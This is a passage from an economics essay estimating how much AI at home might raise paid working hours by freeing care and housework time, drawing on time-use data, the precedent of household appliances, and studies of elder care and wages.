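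The only figure here about care itself comes from *Generative AI use and social disparities in pediatric rehabilitation* (2026), a survey of parents in Türkiye whose children had speech and language disorders. Twenty-eight percent had used ChatGPT to learn about the disorder, and the odds of having done so were about three times as high for fathers as for mothers. One survey in one country is limited evidence, but mothers would benefit if chatbots drew fathers into care work they did not do before.

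In *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, Seo and Chung give several reasons why women use AI less than men. Women rate their own competence lower, see more risk, and have less time to learn because of care work. This shortage of time means that the people with the most work to hand over have the least time to set up the tools. A third of the carers in the charity's survey named lack of time to find and set up new tools as an obstacle.

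### Elder care and relatives' jobs

About 37 million Americans look after someone aged 65 or older without pay, according to figures that Ramirez-Zohfeld and colleagues cite. Any technology that eases this care could restore at most the paid work that the care displaces.

Courtney Van Houtven, Norma Coe and Meghan Skira (2013), in *The Effect of Informal Care on Work and Wages*, followed older Americans over time. They compared each person before and after they began caring, rather than carers with non-carers, because people with poor job prospects are more likely to become the family's carer. Men who helped with personal care, such as bathing and dressing, were 2.4 percentage points less likely to work. Women who stayed in work cut their hours by 3 to 10 a week and earned about 3 percent less an hour. Caring therefore reduces the supply of labor more through shorter hours than through people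 leaving work.

If AI took over a quarter of the work of caring and the paid hours lost to it came back in proportion, an employed daughter caring for her father would do between 45 minutes and two and a half hours more paid work a week. This estimate is probably too high, because she may have given up those hours to be at his house, which software can't do for her.

Katrine Løken, Shelly Lundberg and Julie Riise (2017), in *Lifting the Burden*, studied a 1998 Norwegian reform that paid for more professional care for elderly people in their homes and apartments. After the reform, daughters whose elderly parent lived alone took fewer absences from work of more than two weeks, particularly if they had no siblings. Sons' absences didn't change. Relief from caregiving can therefore reduce absences from paid work, at least when a professional provides the care in person.

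Japan has gone furthest in using machines for elder care, but mostly in institutions. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied Japanese nursing homes, where robots include devices that monitor residents and help lift them. Some prefectures subsidized robots more generously than others, and the economists used these differences as an instrument for robot adoption. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots made the work easier without replacing workers. Keeping staff helps a nursing home keep its beds open, which might free some relatives to work, but the study didn't follow the families.

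There is very little evidence on care machines in private homes. The review *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* reports that companion robots reduced carers' distress, and it found only one trial of software for carers, Cheng's, that was large enough to rely on. Hardly anyone has studied whether a sensor, a robot or an AI agent lets a family carer keep their job. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving monitors and agents to a random half of a few thousand employed carers and comparing the two groups' working hours a year later.

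## How far the appliance comparison holds, and how large the effect on labor supply could be

Nobody has yet measured whether AI at home leads people to do more paid work, so people who predict its effect often start from household appliances. *The New Domestic Revolution*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, argues that women moved into paid work in enormous numbers once machines took over the drudgery, and that this precedent "points one way." But AI differs from appliances in several ways that affect labor supply, and most of them suggest a smaller increase in paid work.

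### Daily chores and occasional paperwork

Appliances sped up heavy chores that somebody had to do almost every day. Chatbots and agents mostly help with clerical tasks, which come up now and then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives the frequency of both kinds of task in 2025:

| Task | Share of people who do it on a given day | Time it takes them | Average for everyone |
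|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and washing up | 65.2% | 1.1 hours | 43 minutes |
| Cleaning, laundry and similar chores | 36.1% | 1.6 hours | 34 minutes |
| Organizing and planning | 15.4% | 0.9 hours | 8 minutes |
| Managing money | 3.2% | 1.0 hours | 2 minutes |
| Using government services | 0.3% | 0.9 hours | Under 1 minute |

If everyone managed their money equally often, each person would do it about once a month. An agent that took over the whole task would then free one hour a month per person, which few employers could use. In 1900, a wife couldn't easily take a job outside the home because her family needed cooked meals and clean clothes every week of the year, whereas few people have ever stayed out of work because of their tax return.

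The number of hours at stake is also much smaller. Greenwood and his co-authors assumed that appliances saved a household 40 hours a week. By Ramey's more cautious figures, women's unpaid work fell by about 18 hours a week between 1900 and 2005, and appliances caused only part of that fall. Household management and shopping for goods now take the average American 3.3 hours a week, so an agent that did all of this work would save less than a fifth of those 18 hours.

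Paperwork may take longer than the diaries suggest. *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (Coyle, 2026) cites an estimate by the journalist Annie Lowrey that Americans spend six working days a year on government bureaucracy, such as renewing licenses, filing taxes and applying for assistance. That is about 48 hours, or three-quarters of the time the diaries record for household management. Lowrey's figure is probably too high, or it includes phone calls and waiting that coders put in other categories. If it is right, an AI that halved that time would save 28 minutes a week on government paperwork alone.

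AI can free large blocks of time, but rarely on a regular schedule. Coyle writes that a British lawyer might charge £12,000 to handle a dead parent's estate, and that chatbots can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free. A family that would otherwise have done this work itself could save dozens of hours, though perhaps only twice in a lifetime. A family that would otherwise have paid the lawyer would save money but do more unpaid work.

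Even in the kitchen, appliances explain only part of the time saved. Harford reports that in the 1960s prosperous women with degrees typically spent four to five hours a day preparing and serving food and cleaning up, compared with less than an hour for the average American woman now. The two groups differ, so the real decline was smaller. He cites Alison Wolf's *The XX Factor* (2013), which attributes most of the decline to frozen dinners, canned soup and other processed food. Factories had taken over much of the cooking, and AI on a phone does nothing similar.

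### Fewer people at home, and faster adoption

About 5 percent of married American women had jobs in 1900. Today most parents with children under 18 have jobs, according to O'Hanlon. Even in Japan, where women do more than four times as much unpaid work as men, 72.8 percent of women of prime working age were in the labor force, according to data used in *The future of unpaid work* (Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023). A new technology can therefore bring far fewer people into work than appliances could.

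Many people who remain outside the labor force don't lack time. Americans aged 75 and over have 7.4 hours of leisure a day, more than any other age group, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Another half hour of free time is unlikely to make them look for a job.

However, small time savings are more useful when most people already have jobs. A woman at home in 1900 had to free enough hours for a whole job, while an employed woman today can sometimes add an hour to the job she has, as the Swedish families who hired cleaners apparently did. AI is therefore more likely to affect how many hours people work than how many people work.

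Households have also taken up AI much faster than they took up appliances. The electric washing machine dates from 1904 and the refrigerator from 1913, but Hertog and colleagues report that appliances became ubiquitous in British and Japanese homes only by the late 1970s. About half of American adults used chatbots within four years of ChatGPT's release. For this reason, Coyle and colleagues expect AI to change household life sooner than appliances did.

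People can adopt a technology quickly without quickly changing how they spend their time. Coyle and colleagues also note that the time Americans spend on most narrowly defined activities shifted by only around five minutes in the two decades before 2024. Smartphones and online shopping became common over the same period. In Britain and Japan, unpaid work has fallen little since the 1980s, although household equipment kept improving.

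The slow spread of appliances may have helped women into work. Employers had decades to drop their rules against hiring married women, and daughters had time to train for better jobs. If AI frees people from housework within a few years, some may not find suitable jobs at once, and Hertog and colleagues warn of temporary unemployment.

### AI also changes jobs and entertainment

AI can write a family's letter to the landlord and the business letters an employer used to pay someone to write. It may therefore free a woman's time at home while lowering the pay she could earn outside it. A washing machine also saved time at home, but it didn't change what an office paid its typists.

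In the appliance era, rising pay and new household technology both encouraged people to take paid work, and in the model by Greenwood and his co-authors each strengthened the other's effect. If AI lowers pay in the jobs that people at home could take, that extra effect will be missing.

Women may also gain less than men from AI at work. Seo and Chung report that women who use AI face a penalty because others judge them less competent.

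Some older technologies also changed work and leisure. The sewing machine that Ager and Coluccia studied changed factories as well as homes. Television reached American homes in the same decades as many appliances, so entertainment was improving then too. But unlike a washing machine, a single AI subscription can affect a person's chores, job and evening entertainment at once.

### Harford's lessons and the case for a larger effect

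Harford draws lessons for AI from this history. He warns that consequences that make sense in hindsight can be hard to foresee. Cheaper stitching, for example, led some women to have children earlier and others to postpone marriage. He also stresses that elasticity matters, meaning how much more of something people want once it becomes easier.

Harford also argues that social progress sometimes comes from people with the basest motives. Isaac Singer beat his partner Mary Ann, and when he first saw a sewing machine he complained that it would do away with the only thing that kept women quiet. His company then sold hundreds of thousands of the machines to women. Harford's point is fair, but the seller's motives may matter more with AI. A woman could see how many shirts she had sewn on a Singer, but a family can't easily tell whether an AI agent chose the cheapest flight or the one that paid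 the agent's maker a commission.

The first lesson is a reason to doubt that history points only one way. It also means AI's effect could be larger than its record so far suggests, because agents and robots may be able to do more kinds of tasks than any appliance. A dishwasher only washes dishes, but OpenAI's models already do fairly well on a wide range of errands. Hertog and colleagues estimate that technology could take over more than half the time spent on every major kind of domestic work except childcare.

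The hours that tasks take matter more than the number of tasks. All the errands an agent can do on a screen add up to a few hours a week, while cooking, cleaning and laundry take the average person about nine. English (2026) argues in *We Need Rosie from the Jetsons, Not Another Chatbot* that the inventions that helped ordinary people most took over their unpaid work, and that another such invention is overdue. He is right that it would require a robot, but the robots on sale in late 2026 still need a person's help with much of the housework.

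### From saved time to paid work

A simple formula gives the likely size of the effect:

**change in weekly paid hours = hours saved a week × share of the saved time that becomes paid work**

Suppose that AI saves each worker half an hour a week, the amount Google's researchers assumed for the average adult. If workers spend 40 percent of it on their jobs, as remote workers said they did with the commuting time they saved, each works 12 minutes longer a week (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 hours). That is about half a percent of a 38-hour week, or the equivalent of one extra full-time worker for every 190. Employed Americans averaged 5.02 hours of work a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and using that average of 35 hours a week raises the estimate only to 0.6 percent.

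If people spend none of the time AI saves them on paid work, the effect on labor supply is zero, however large the saving. That would fit the extra leisure browsing in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* and the results for water taps in Tangier.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues forecast a much larger saving: machines could do 39 percent of domestic work within ten years. Americans do 3.32 hours of unpaid work a day, or 23.2 hours a week, and 39 percent of that is 9.1 hours. If 40 percent of the time saved became paid work, people would work 3.6 hours more a week, an increase of 9.5 percent on a 38-hour week. The table gives the increase on the same basis for other combinations.

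| Time saved a week | None becomes paid work | 10% does | 40% does | 60% does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (the low end of Google's range) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 98 minutes (half of household management and shopping for goods) | 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 9.1 hours (39% of all unpaid work) | 0 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 14.3 |

The effect on labor supply depends more on how much time AI saves than on the share of that time people turn into paid work, unless the share is close to zero. If people turned all of a half-hour saving into paid work, their hours would rise by only 1.3 percent. If they turned just a tenth of a nine-hour saving into paid work, their hours would rise by 2.4 percent. The time saved also varies far more than the share, by a factor of about a hundred between the top and bottom rows. A large effect therefore depends mainly on whether machines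 become able to cook, clean and do laundry.

The 9.5 percent figure is much too high as a forecast. The experts estimated what would be technically possible, and many households won't buy the machines. The average of 23.2 hours also includes retired people, who do more unpaid work than most people with jobs.

Rising standards would reduce the saving further. If machines cut the time each task takes by 39 percent and the demand elasticity is 0.5, people do more of each task and save 5.1 hours instead of 9.1. Large time savings also seem less likely to become paid work. Among the Swedish families who bought the most cleaning, only about 27 percent of the saved time went to paid work. After both adjustments, people would work 1.4 hours longer, an increase of 3.6 percent. That would still be a large change for a whole economy, but it requires robots that don't yet exist.

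### People who need a whole block of time

The formula treats every saved hour alike, so it misses people who would take a job only if they could free enough time for one. Hertog and colleagues tried to count these people using time diaries from Britain and Japan. They matched 19 household tasks to similar paid jobs and used existing estimates of how far machines could take over those jobs. They then reduced the time each person's diary showed for the household tasks accordingly.

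They looked for people aged 20 to 59 who were neither working nor studying and did some unpaid work on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. They counted anyone who would gain enough time to have more than eight free hours in that period as a possible full-time worker, and anyone who would have between four and eight as a possible part-time worker.

| Share of people aged 20–59 | Could work full-time | Could work part-time |
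|---|---|---|
| Japanese women | About 2% | 5–7% |
| British women | About 0.5% | About 4% |
| British men | About 1% | About 2% |
| Japanese men | About 0.3% | About 1% |

In this calculation, machines do 50 to 60 percent of all unpaid work, which saves the women who do it about three hours on a weekday. Even so, at most 5.8 percent of British women and 9.3 percent of Japanese women would have enough time for a new job. Many others already have jobs, and some would still have too much care work to take one. The estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that everyone with enough free time would take a job.

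The borrowed estimates are weak evidence. They rely on judgments that machine learning researchers made more than a decade ago. The scores for shopping and household management come from the jobs of janitors, cleaners and maids, so they are a poor guide to what an AI agent can do with an insurance form. One set of scores puts the automatable share of childcare at 8 percent and another at 56 percent. Using the higher figure considerably increases the estimated number of younger women who could work part-time.

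Parents of small children would benefit least. Women in their thirties could save the most time, but few of them would get a block of free time long enough for a job. In the American time diaries, adults without a job who live with a child under six spend 3.3 hours a day on child care as their main activity, almost twice as much as those with a job. Saving them time on shopping and paperwork would not reduce those hours of child care.

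The share of women who could take a part-time job was highest among those in their fifties in Britain, at 5 to 7 percent, and among those aged 40 and over in Japan, at 6 to 9 percent. Their children need less care by then. Some of these women look after a parent or husband, though, and software alone could free a useful block of time for carers who spend 11 hours a week on appointments and insurers.

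A few people starting work could add about as much labor as everyone who already has a job working slightly longer. Of every 1,000 Americans aged 15 and over, about 600 have jobs. If each of them worked 0.2 hours more a week, they would add 120 hours, while five of the other 400 taking 20-hour jobs would add 100. An average saving of half an hour would not bring five people into work if it were spread evenly, but it might if a small number of carers saved five hours each.

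### Lower pay and better entertainment

AI could also reduce paid work by enough to cancel these gains. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a city or region where people either work in local services or stay at home. Each person works only if the wage makes up for the value of the home production they would give up and the unpleasantness of the job. When firms replace workers with AI, the demand for labor and the wage both fall, and people who were only just willing to work at the old wage drop out.

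AI at home would affect the same decision by lowering the pay a person requires to take a job. Suppose a father would take a job for at least $600 a week and employers offer $590. An agent that handles the family's errands might lower his minimum to $585, and he would then take the job. If AI at work also lowered the offer to $580, he would stay at home.

A very small pay cut could offset the effect of half an hour of saved housework on hours worked. In their study of video games, Aguiar and colleagues assumed that a one percent pay cut lowers hours by 0.86 percent. At that rate, a cut of 0.6 percent would cancel the half-percent gain in hours worked. A lasting cut would have to be larger, because it also makes people poorer, which gives them a reason to keep working.

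The Adam Smith Institute expects competition to turn the savings from automation into lower prices, which would let the same wage buy more. This could offset some of the fall in pay, though a person who loses a job to AI would gain little from cheaper goods.

Better entertainment could just as easily cancel the gain in working hours. If AI entertainment reduced all workers' hours by a quarter as much as Aguiar and colleagues think computers and games reduced young men's hours, people would on balance work no more than before.
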